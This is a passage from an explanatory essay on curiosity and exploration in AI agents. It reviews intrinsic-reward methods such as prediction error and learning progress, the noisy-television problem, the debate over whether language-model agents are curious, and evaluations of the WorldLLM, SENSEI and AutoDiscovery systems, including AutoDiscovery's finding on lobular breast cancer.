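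Finally, choosing one step at a time can be short-sighted because, as *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, an agent may first need a step with little immediate gain to learn more later. Suppose the survey lists each cartridge by serial number, and the manufacturer publishes a table that converts serial numbers into dates. The table alone gives no information about why there is lead in the water, so its expected gain is zero. The serial numbers are meaningless without the table, but the two together would show whether the cartridges were worn out.

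An agent could remedy this by planning further ahead, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With 100 possible queries that each have two outcomes, the agent compares 100 options for one step, 20,000 for two and 4 million for three. A language model might choose better by using its general knowledge than by doing this calculation, because a model trained on text about many product surveys may fetch the table first.

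## Curiosity as a reward, and whether language-model agents have it

An agent that calculates the value of each query needs explicit hypotheses and accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error with a numerical reward. Since 1990, researchers in that field have tried rewarding the agent for learning something and letting it discover which actions lead to that, instead of having it calculate each query's value. They call this signal an intrinsic reward, as opposed to the extrinsic reward for completing a task, and often call the resulting behaviour curiosity. In November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues drew on this work to argue that current language-model agents are not curious.

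### Rewarding prediction errors

The early systems are history now. They were small neural networks that learned each environment from scratch, without a language model. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design from 1990 had two parts: a world model that predicted the next observation, and a controller that chose actions and earned

reward = c × error in predicting the next observation

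where c is a constant. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains the idea. The controller seeks out situations that the world model predicts badly, and the world model learns from them. The error then shrinks, the reward shrinks with it, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on.

This is hard to apply to images. If an agent has to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze will keep its error high forever, although they make no difference to anything it does. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore had the agent predict features of the next frame instead of its pixels. They trained a network to look at two successive frames and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network has no reason to represent the leaves, because they don't help with that task. If φ(s)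 stands for the features of frame s, and φ̂ for a second network's prediction of them, then

reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(next frame) − φ(next frame)‖²

where η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues called this the intrinsic curiosity module.

In one test, an agent in a 3D maze earned a point only when it reached a vest 270 steps away. It learned to do this reliably with the curiosity reward and never without it. When the vest was 350 steps away, it succeeded in 66% of training runs. Another agent played Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game and got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, possibly because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. It never got across a later pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, so it received no sign that there was anything on the other side.

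Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a stranger prediction problem. One network, f, has random weights that never change. Another, f̂, learns to imitate its output on the frames the agent has seen. The reward for a frame x is

reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The imitation is poor on frames unlike those the agent has seen, so the agent gets a larger reward for reaching unfamiliar places. This rewards novelty more than surprise, because the agent doesn't predict what will happen next.

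On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the agent scored an average of 8,152. The human average was 4,753, and the same training method without the bonus scored 2,497. The agent beat the human average on three of six hard games, but in Pitfall! it found no reward. It rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them on nearer ones. Once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations may have stayed rewarding because they remained rare in the agent's experience.

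### The noisy-television problem

Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for errors in predicting the next frame. It scored 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict whether it would cross. Its prediction error, and so its reward, stayed high there no matter how often it visited.

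Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an example that Pathak and colleagues take from Schmidhuber (2010). If an agent watches a screen of white noise, every frame is new and no pixel is predictable, so a reward for prediction error never runs out. The features that Pathak and colleagues use can filter out noise that has nothing to do with the agent. Their agent still found the vest when static covered 40% of its view. The filter is less likely to help at the doorway, where the randomness affected the agent's own movements.

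Prediction error is a poor guide to what an agent should investigate because only one of its causes, too little experience, is a good reason to look again. Burda and colleagues list that cause along with randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best prediction.

Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward learning progress:

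reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent can watch a random screen, explore a room it could learn to predict, or stay in a room it knows well:

| | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable room | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Familiar room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A reward for error favours the screen, where the error is 1.0, over the learnable room, where it is 0.8. Rewarding the agent for reducing its error instead draws it to the room and gives it a reason to leave once the error there stops falling. Schmidhuber tested this reward for progress in an artificial world of 100 states that responded partly at random. The world model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

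The distinction between surprisal and Bayesian surprise explains why this works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) show in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, average surprisal equals the expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the rules. The surprisal from the random screen, like that from the coin toss in the water-filter example, is all randomness. Where nothing is random, average surprisal equals expected information gain, so rewarding prediction error works well.

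### Why progress is hard to measure

Schmidhuber had a remedy in 1991, but researchers were still rewarding prediction error in 2017 because, according to Pathak and colleagues, nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure progress. The obvious method is to train the world model on each new observation and then test it again, which takes a lot of computation. A neural network also learns slowly, so a single observation may hardly change its error.

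Errors also fluctuate. If the random screen gives an error of 1.1 on one visit and 0.9 on the next, the agent measures progress of 0.2, which is close to the learnable room's 0.3. Averaging over many visits would remove this false progress, but by then the agent may have learned most of what it could from the learnable room.

The choice of which predictions to test also matters. A network could memorise one frame of static and predict that frame perfectly without getting any better at predicting the next. Testing on later observations avoids this but delays the reward. Real progress can also be slow to appear. If the error on a difficult subject stays at 0.8 for a long time before dropping to 0.4, the subject looks like noise until the drop, and an agent that follows progress would probably give up on it.

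*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes another way to reward learning progress, but describes reliable exploration despite such distractions as an open problem. It also cites evidence that people naturally monitor their learning progress when they explore.

### The argument that language-model agents only sample

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents explore "stochastically", by random sampling, and not out of curiosity. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's weights normally don't change while it works. The weights define a fixed function that takes in a context and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers can make the output more varied, generate several answers and keep the best, or retrieve documents for the model to read, but these methods only change what goes into the function or how software samples from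 it. The agent may learn a lot about its environment in the everyday sense while the function stays the same.

They would reserve the word for systems that meet a set of commitments, and they propose behavioral tests for all but the last:

| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment: predict how it will respond to the agent's actions | The agent predicts the outcome of an action, and the tester compares this with what happens |
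| Update from interaction: improve these predictions during the episode because of what the agent observes | After a set of observations, errors on new cases fall by more than they do for an agent that didn't receive them |
| Act to learn: choose actions that should improve the predictions | Among actions about equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the tester removes the intrinsic signal |
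| Retain the improvement: keep it beyond the context window | Accuracy survives when the tester clears the context, but not when the tester also clears the agent's stored memory |
| Choose what to investigate: decide what to predict without being given a target | None |

A system that meets the first four is curious about a subject people have given it. What the researchers call open-ended curiosity also requires the last.

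The researchers intend the tests for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but the act-to-learn test is hard to apply to an ordinary language-model agent, which has no separate intrinsic signal for a tester to remove. A noisy-television test might work better. A tester could give the agent some spare tool calls, a function that returns random numbers, and an undocumented function that follows a rule. An agent that acts to learn should keep calling the rule-following function until it can predict its output, and stop calling the random one after a few tries.

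The researchers also judge existing systems by their published designs. They reject the label "curiosity" for two training methods, CDE and CoVo, because the bonuses depend on how unusual the model's own output is rather than on what the model has learned about its environment. Reflexion stores an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager stores code for skills it has acquired. Both have memories that grow during use, but neither scores its predictions or chooses actions in order to learn from them. The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to raise a score, work on problems that people have defined. This last objection applies only to open-ended curiosity, so either system could still be curious within its given problem.

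Three systems come closer, though none fully chooses what to investigate. The researchers give *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) as their example of a system that meets the first four commitments. They say that the next actions of *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) and AutoDiscovery also depend on what each system expects to learn.

The researchers write that when a system may do the relevant computation inside a neural network and nobody has tested it, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity, not that it lacks curiosity. This rule is sensible, but it also applies to ordinary language-model agents, so it supports a weaker claim than the researchers' headline position that current agents "do not explore curiously".

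### What WorldLLM and SENSEI achieve

WorldLLM learns the rules of a small text game in which water turns seeds into plants, and plants feed baby animals until they grow. One language model predicts the result of each action using a list of hypotheses in its prompt. Another reads recent results and proposes new hypotheses, and an algorithm usually keeps those that make the results more probable. A separate experimenter chooses the actions. For an action a in state s that leads to state s′, with hypotheses H, Levy and colleagues compared a reward for prediction error with a reward for learning progress:

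prediction error = −log P(s′ | s, a, H)

learning progress = | log P(s′ | s, a, previous H) − log P(s′ | s, a, current H) |

The score measures how well the language model predicted test cases over all of training. A score of 1 means its predictions were perfect throughout, and 0 means they were no better than with no hypotheses.

| How the experimenter chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
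|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Reward for learning progress | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Reward for learning progress, smoothed within groups of similar events | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Fixed policy that matched the mix of events in the test | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Learning progress did worse than random choice, the reverse of Schmidhuber's result. The formula gives a reward only when the system has just changed its hypotheses. The share of proposals the system accepted fell from about 20% to 2%, so nearly all the rewards were zero and the experimenter had little to learn from. The smoothed version did better but relied on groups the researchers had defined by hand.

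The game also suited the reward for prediction error in ways that other environments often would not. It seems to contain nothing like a noisy television, and its more complex events had longer descriptions, which were harder for the language model to predict. Prediction error was therefore highest for the events most worth studying. Levy and colleagues warn that this relationship may not hold in more complex environments.

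The system's hypotheses were also narrow. Many simply listed examples, and when the researchers changed the wording of the game's messages, the hypotheses no longer helped with the more complex events. The researchers used a small model, Phi-3-mini, and a stronger one might find more general rules.

SENSEI uses a language model to decide what is interesting. GPT-4 looks at pairs of images from an earlier exploration run and picks the more interesting one, and a smaller network learns to reproduce these preferences as a score. An agent then explores with the reward

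reward = interest + β × disagreement

Disagreement is the variance among several networks' predictions of what will happen next, much as in query by committee. The weight β is higher when the agent is already somewhere interesting, so it first heads for a promising place and then tries new things there.

In a dungeon game, SENSEI picked up keys and opened locked doors more often than Plan2Explore, an agent that relies on disagreement alone. With a simulated robot arm at a desk, SENSEI touched most objects more often, while Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm. When Sancaktar and colleagues removed the disagreement term, the agent carried a key to a locked chest and stayed there. Standing at the chest with the key scored as interesting, and opening it would have ended the episode. The model's interestingness score helped the agent find the chest, but the agent also needed a reward for trying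 actions whose outcomes it could not yet predict.

Neither WorldLLM nor SENSEI has a language model choose its own next step. WorldLLM's experimenter is a small neural network that receives a symbolic description of the game. In SENSEI, GPT-4 is used only before this exploration starts. The two systems show that language models can supply a curious system with hypotheses, predictions and judgments about what matters, but they are weak evidence about whether a language model left to choose its own actions would be curious.

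### Learning from context

One reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models do learn during an episode, from the text in their context. Their predictions can improve as results accumulate, which some researchers interpret as implicit Bayesian updating. Fixed weights don't rule this out, because Bayes' theorem is also a fixed rule, yet it turns new evidence into new beliefs.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning from context can meet the requirements to predict the environment and update from interaction. But they deny that it makes an agent act in order to learn, and they say no change to the prompt or sampling would fix this.

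The tests of experiment choice in the previous section are evidence against such a general claim. The best models in Igoe and colleagues' biology tests chose experiments better than chance, while some models in Karim and Keon's tests kept repeating measurements even when every reading was exact, which brings no learning progress. All of these models had fixed weights, so fixed weights cannot explain why some investigated so much better than others. A model that chooses well may still be imitating how scientists choose experiments, without predicting what it will learn. Only tests in unfamiliar settings could distinguish imitation from prediction.

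Elmoznino and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether learning from context can drive curiosity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many randomly generated environments and then froze it. In a new environment, it could learn only from its context. They then trained a separate policy to choose actions, with a reward for each observation that depended on how much it helped the frozen network predict later ones:

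reward = sum over later observations of [ log P(with this observation in context) − log P(with it hidden) ]

In one task, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in a checkerboard pattern. A policy rewarded for surprisal chose the noisy squares and learned less about the function than a policy that measured at random. The more reward it earned, the worse it did on the test. The policy with the new reward avoided the noise and did as well as one trained directly on the test score. In Mastermind, a game of guessing a secret colour code, both rewards worked until the researchers added a colour that scrambled the feedback. The surprisal policy then did worse than random guessing, while the new reward kept working. A task about discovering the rules of potions gave a similar result.

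In these tasks, each result depends on the action and the unknown rules, but not on earlier actions. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when the current state also matters and outcomes are partly random, no reward built from a finite number of the network's predictions can always measure information gain without bias. For instance, someone who learns which room they are in can better predict what they will see next, and the new reward would count this as learning even if they have learned nothing about how the building works.

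Amayuelas and colleagues take this to mean that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. The proof shows that the reward is biased in other settings, but not that it would fail there, and the researchers didn't test it in those settings. Reading documents or running separate laboratory tests mostly leaves the environment unchanged, whereas each edit to a program changes what the next edit will do.

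The frozen networks were trained specifically for these tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general models are often badly calibrated, that learning from context tends to slow as the context grows, and that a predictor trained on random actions may do worse on the data a curious policy collects. Their results show that learning from context can supply a useful curiosity signal, but the policy was trained separately to seek it.

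### Tool use and reinforcement learning

Another reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world, since they run commands, read the output and change course. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient. This is correct, because an agent could run many commands without improving its predictions. They also make the stronger claim that current tool-using agents do not use their observations to measurably improve a prediction.

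Their evidence is the solution-injection study by Engländer and colleagues, which measured whether agents used a planted answer, not whether their predictions improved. The study also used open-weight models from 2025. In later tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 usually diagnosed an unannounced change in its environment and revised its strategy. That is hard to do without learning from observations, but it doesn't show that the agent chose actions in order to learn.

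A third reply is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. Amayuelas and colleagues object that these changes normally happen between episodes, too late to help an agent choose its next action. But an agent can investigate without changing its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their policy to explore new environments without further training, and a language model could in principle learn to do the same. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that training methods of this kind complicate their argument.

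But ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a habit. If the reward depends only on completing tasks, the agent learns to investigate only as far as doing so raises its score. Where a familiar routine is usually enough to complete the task, training may even teach the agent not to investigate.

### Whether curiosity has to outlast the context window

The requirement to retain improvements beyond the context window has a weaker basis than the others. Amayuelas and colleagues find four recurring ingredients in the older research: a predictor that can learn, updates from current interaction, a reward for improvement, and actions chosen in relation to that reward. They add persistence only when they turn this list into commitments for language-model agents. Schmidhuber's 1991 definition of curiosity, the desire to improve a predictor of how an environment reacts, doesn't include it either.

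This omission may have occurred because the older systems stored what they learned in their weights, where it persisted automatically, so nobody needed to ask for persistence. A language model's context can disappear when a session ends, which makes persistence a question for the first time. A long research project can easily exceed one context window, and an agent that forgets its results may repeat the same experiments.

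Curiosity doesn't require persistence, though these are good reasons to want it. A person with severe amnesia who explores a strange house, opening the doors most likely to explain its layout, is surely curious even if they will remember nothing tomorrow. Requiring persistence also gives odd results for agents. An agent that investigated a question superbly within one context window and then lost everything would not count as curious, but it would if it had saved its conclusions to a file and could use them later, even though it chose every experiment in the same way.

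Amayuelas and colleagues are inconsistent about how long the improvement must last. They say in one place that the agent must retain it "throughout the episode" and in another that it must persist beyond the context window. An inquiry that fits inside one window could meet the first standard but not the second. Retention can also be partial. WorldLLM carries its hypotheses forward but revises them using only the latest 150 transitions, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it forget.

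It therefore seems better to treat persistence as a stipulation and test it separately from whether an agent acts to learn. Changing the scaffold can improve what an agent remembers, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games illustrate, but better memory won't necessarily make the agent choose more informative actions.

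## Searching for hypotheses by how surprising the results are

Of the three systems that Amayuelas and colleagues place closest to curiosity, only AutoDiscovery has a language model propose the investigations. The user supplies a dataset but no question. The system generates hypotheses about the data, tests them by running code, and uses more of its budget to explore near results that shifted the model's stated beliefs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle developed it with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Ai2 opened a hosted version in February 2026, and according to its *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May.

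### From a dataset to a reward

Agarwal and colleagues organise the search as a tree. Each node is a hypothesis the system has tested, and its children are hypotheses that the model proposed after reading the results along that branch. Each round goes as follows:

1. Software picks a node to extend.
2. The model reads the experiments on the path from the root to that node, plans a new analysis, and states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
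3. Software shows the model the hypothesis 30 times and asks each time whether it is true or false.
4. The model writes and runs Python code to test the hypothesis, with up to six attempts. Further copies of the model interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.
5. Software asks the true-or-false question again, this time with the results in view.
6. If the model's average belief has crossed 0.5, the round counts as a surprise and earns a reward of 1. Software credits this to every node on the path back to the root.

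The choice in step 1 uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node H gets a score:

score(H) = surprises at or below H / visits to H + C × √( 2 log(visits to H's parent) / visits to H )

The first term raises the score of branches that have produced surprises more often, and the second raises the score of branches the search has visited less. Suppose one branch has produced 6 surprises in 20 visits and another has produced 1 in 4, their parent has 24 visits, and C is 1. The scores are 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 and 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51, so the search goes to the second branch even though its rate of surprises is slightly lower.

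For the beliefs, the software starts from a flat distribution and adds up the answers. If the model answers "true" a times out of 30 before the test and b times out of 30 after it, its average belief is

before: (1 + a) / 32

after: (1 + a + b) / 62

The second figure is roughly an average of the earlier and later answers, which has some odd consequences:

| "True" before | "True" after | Average belief | Surprise? |
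|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 → 0.45 | Yes |
| 24 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 0.78 → 0.53 | No |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 → 0.48 | Yes |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.97 → 0.52 | No |

The search earns the full reward in the second-to-last row, where an uncertain belief shifts slightly and stays uncertain, but earns nothing in the last row, where an experiment almost completely overturns a unanimous belief.

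A revision in February 2026 dealt with much of this. The reward now grows with the size of the shift, and the model chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. Yes-or-no answers had exaggerated moderate beliefs, because a model that only moderately favours "true" may still give that answer nearly every time.

Agarwal and colleagues also explain why software combines the answers instead of the model. GPT-4o gave the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan a probability of 0.96. After reading 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it gave 0.51, as if its earlier estimate had no weight. The software's formula gives 0.74. But if the facts on each side are equally strong, they cancel out, and Bayes' theorem would leave the probability of a true-or-false claim at 0.96. The formula is useful because it gives the earlier estimate a fixed weight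 against new evidence, but it is a rather loose version of Bayesian updating.

### Whether the search finds more surprises

The researchers gave AutoDiscovery 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. They compared its tree search with four simpler strategies that used the same model and reward: proposing every hypothesis independently, following a single chain, always extending the best node, and keeping the best eight nodes at each level. With GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other strategies and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery did no better than always extending the best node. The researchers suspect that o4-mini repeats itself less, leaving the tree search less to fix.

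These counts measure how well the search finds things that surprise the model. To see whether people would be surprised too, the researchers recruited people with master's degrees or doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants rated how strongly they believed each hypothesis and how interesting and useful it was. A finding apparently counted as surprising if it contradicted the belief rating. Some of the hypotheses came from searches that used a different reward, based on the model's own statement of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

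| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

In the first column, asking a model whether something is surprising works very badly, while measuring how its answers change works fairly well. But the participants were not specialists in the datasets, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. More of the system's surprises came from refuting hypotheses the model had rated likely than from confirming ones it had rated unlikely, so the 67% may largely mean that the model is good at generating plausible hypotheses that turn out to be false.

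The other two columns barely change. The simpler explanation is that the surprising findings were no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to measure or to guide a search, and they may be right.

### Old findings that kept counting as new

Suppose AutoDiscovery analyses the survey of water filters. The model predicts less lead in homes with filters, the data show no difference, and the surprising result earns a reward. AutoDiscovery then tests the same claim in rented homes, homes with children and older homes. If the model states its prior each time without access to the earlier results, that prior will still favour the claim that filters work, and each near-repeat will earn another reward.

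*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026) identified this flaw. For the paper, experts in neuroscience and social science compared AutoDiscovery's hypotheses with the five most similar earlier findings. They judged that these substantially implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini read the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before stating its prior. Over runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the average number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53. The paper calls the 37.5% difference spurious surprises, but this is a net figure. More than half of the original surprises no longer counted as surprising, while other hypotheses, equal to 16% of the original number, became surprising for the first time. Some of these new surprises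 could be real exceptions to what the system had found, and others could be cases where the earlier results misled the model.

The obvious repair is to reward the search only for surprises measured against these updated priors. It made no difference to how many such surprises the search found. A reward arrives after the system has spent its budget on a test, and the original search picked at random among the hypotheses waiting at each node. The researchers therefore changed how the system picks:

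- Belief-update filtering. The model states its belief in each candidate with and without the earlier evidence. If the two differ by more than 0.2, the system drops the candidate, because earlier findings probably give away the answer.
- Diversity. Among the remaining candidates, the system tests the one least similar to its 25 nearest predecessors.
- De-duplication. The system removes reworded copies during the search. The original did so only at the end.

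With all three changes and the new reward, runs of 500 hypotheses found 30.62% more surprises on average, or about 41 more per run, measured against updated priors. About half of the gain came from removing duplicates, since the full method beat the old search with de-duplication by only 13.37%, or about 21 surprises. The scoring used the same model and the same retrieval of earlier findings as the filtering, so the search partly favored hypotheses that would score well. Nobody checked whether the extra surprises were true or valuable.

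The filtering can also remove tests that would reveal an anomaly. If the water filters had generally failed, that evidence might lower the model's belief that they work in newly built homes from 0.9 to 0.3. The system would then drop that hypothesis untested, even though a success in new homes would be an excellent clue to what goes wrong in old ones. An anomaly is possible only when earlier findings support a strong prediction, and the rule removes tests of such predictions. The rule is still sensible on average, since the researchers found that candidates with large shifts in belief were less likely to end in a surprise, but they acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve a second look.

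### Errors and chance

A reward for shifts in belief avoids the simplest form of the noisy-television problem, but a bug in the analysis can still trigger it. If the code swaps two columns, the result may contradict a well-founded belief, and the search will explore that branch further.

Errors are therefore more common among the rewarded results than among the results overall. In a check of 175 experiments on one dataset, the researchers judged that about 98% of the programs had faithfully carried out the plan. Suppose the other 2% give the wrong answer, and that the model's expectations are right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the model's expectation is wrong for 100, and the code correctly reports 98 of these. The code also wrongly contradicts 18 of the 900 correct expectations, so 18 of the 116 surprises, or 16%, are mistakes. If the model's expectations are right 98% of the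 time instead, there are about 20 real surprises and 20 false ones, so about half are mistakes. As models' expectations become more accurate, a larger share of surprises will be mistakes, unless their analyses improve just as fast.

Chance also produces false discoveries. If a system tests 500 relationships that do not exist and accepts any result that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time, it will report about 25 of them. AutoDiscovery's belief step considers one hypothesis and its result, so it does not account for how many others were tested. Statisticians have methods for tests that arrive one after another, and *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) draws on several of them. In one, called alpha-investing, the researcher starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some of it on each test, and regains some with each discovery. This method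 seems well suited to a system that searches for surprises.

Rewarding only hypotheses that hold up would create the opposite problem. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) measures the share of a system's hypotheses that pass a statistical test on unseen data, and warns that the system could raise this share by proposing obvious ones. The paper therefore also counts how many published patterns the system rediscovers. This second measure discourages trivial hypotheses but gives no credit for new findings.

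A human analyst who got a startling result would probably look for a bug first. AutoDiscovery has a reviewing step, but it applies equally to dull and startling results. The prompt for planning the next experiment also specifies something "creative, independent, and self contained" and encourages the model to leave the previous topic. A surprise makes the search more likely to return to nearby hypotheses, but nothing requires the system to find out why the surprise occurred. The system can notice a surprise and roughly choose where to go next, but it does little diagnosis in between.

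### A surprise about lobular breast cancer

The best-documented discovery from AutoDiscovery is about invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors have long thought attracts little immune activity. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran the system on data from 1,097 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied public collection.

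The first run, which had no expert input, tested 100 hypotheses and classed 27 as positive, meaning that the analysis had made them more believable. None was clinically useful. A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short notes on the positive hypotheses, and the system used these notes in a second run of 500 hypotheses. Of these, 108 were positive, 13 of them with a shift of more than 0.2. The team pursued the third on the list, that two genes, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in lobular tumours than in the more common ductal ones. The genes code for PD-1 and PD-L1, proteins that can restrain immune cells and that some immunotherapy drugs block.

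The team found the same difference, though small, in a separate European dataset of 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. The median for PDCD1 was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal ones, and for CD274 it was 5.51 and 5.45, each with a p-value just above 0.03. Laboratory staining also showed more immune cells carrying PD-1 in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours contain immune cells, but it doesn't show that they contain more than ductal tumours, because the team stained no ductal tumours.

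It is hard to say how much the search for surprise contributed to the finding. An immunotherapy expert wrote the notes, and the finding the team chose was about immunotherapy. The second run was also five times as long as the first, and there was no run of 500 without notes for comparison. Ai2 (2026) announced the finding in its September newsletter as an unexpected signal that the system had surfaced, without mentioning the notes or the fruitless first run.

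The finding was also less new to the field than the model's surprise suggested. *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had compared the two cancers eight years earlier, using the same American collection, and the same European one for validation. Majumder and colleagues cite it and say they add evidence across more subtypes of the disease and from tissue samples, which seems a fair description of a useful result. But AutoDiscovery's prior comes from a language model's answers, which may not reflect a paper even if it was in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues suggested in the original study that future versions could consult the literature when measuring surprise, which would help.

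### Surprise and importance

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, give an example of a surprising result that was unhelpful. One dataset in the original study lists hurricanes, with their death tolls and a rating of how feminine each name sounds. In their run, AutoDiscovery's most surprising output was the hypothesis that property damage has a U-shaped relationship with the femininity of a name. The model gave this a probability of 0.73 before seeing the data and 0.26 afterwards. The top result was therefore the refutation of a conjecture that the model had made up itself and that perhaps nobody else had ever held.

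Their own system investigated why names seemed related to deaths at all. It attributed the pattern to the period, because storms in the 1960s had only female names and several of them were catastrophic. It did this by keeping a main hypothesis alongside rival explanations and checks for flaws in the data. When a result departs from the system's prediction, it becomes either a new line of investigation or a reason to doubt the current one. This is much closer to how Kuhn's scientists treated anomalies.

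Chen and colleagues also compared five systems on 40 datasets. Another model scored each finding for how well the evidence supported it and how much it added to a basic analysis. Findings that scored well on both made up 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's output, 12.3% of a plain agent's and 24.5% of the output from Chen's system. Each system was allowed only 40 runs of code per dataset, whereas AutoDiscovery had 500 hypotheses in the original study. A tree search can gather little information about which branches are good in 40 steps, so the limit probably put AutoDiscovery at a disadvantage.

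*Searching for What Matters* (2026) used 15 large generated datasets with realistic column names. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted 351 hidden causes of some outcome, such as customers leaving, in the data. All the systems with a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System | Share of its hypotheses that were right | Share of planted causes it found |
|---|---|---|
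| Language model that could not run code | 18% | 33% |
| AutoDiscovery | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Code, a general programming agent | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent | 47% | 51% |

AutoDiscovery did only slightly better than a model that could not test anything. The researchers suggest that its reward may favour unexpected associations over real but unsurprising causes, but they did not check this by running AutoDiscovery with a different reward. A hypothesis also had to state the size of the effect to within 10%, which AutoDiscovery was not designed to do.

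HypAgent, the researchers' own system, searches for what its accepted hypotheses leave unexplained, rather than for surprising results. Each time it accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts what that hypothesis explains from the outcome and looks for the cause of what is left. This addresses the problem of old findings counting as new by using the data instead of asking a model what it believes. When the researchers removed this step, duplicates rose by 69%. However, the method needs an outcome to explain, so a person has already partly decided what to investigate, which AutoDiscovery leaves open.

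### What students and scientists found

In spring 2026, students at the University of Washington tried AutoDiscovery on problems in materials science. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reports that 25 teams made proposals, ten projects went ahead, and the students checked the output against the evidence and published research. It describes four of the ten:

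- Batteries. The system found that the routine tests used to check a battery's health may themselves wear it out. This was only a correlation, and a controlled experiment would have to confirm it.
- Polymers. In six million simulations, the students found an apparent exception to an old rule about where two ways of estimating an atom's charge disagree most. They traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception.
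- Light-sensitive proteins. The system suggested that a light-sensitive segment works best when a few strong contacts hold it in place, instead of many weak ones. This matched every design the group had tested in the laboratory, and also a long-established principle of how proteins bind.
- Nuclear reactors. On 24,000 simulated reactor configurations, about half of the hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. On real measurements, the system produced about 15 possible leads.

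The reactor group blamed the failure on the simulated numbers, because the model's expectations come from the real world. If the numbers follow unfamiliar rules, nearly every result is surprising and the reward can no longer be used to tell them apart. The planted causes in *Searching for What Matters* may have created the same problem. But the polymer data were simulated too, so simulation alone can't explain the failure.

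Scientists who tried the system early gave similar accounts in Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026). The oncologist Kelly Paulson, who later worked on the lobular cancer study, first saw it confirm what her team already knew, which raised their confidence in it. Fabio Favoretto, a marine ecologist, found some hypotheses "less valid" but still instructive. Sanchaita Hazra, an economist, had been studying how academics edit AI-written text. The system found that authors with doctorates edited such text considerably more than those with lower degrees, a pattern she had not been looking for. She confirmed it independently and published it.

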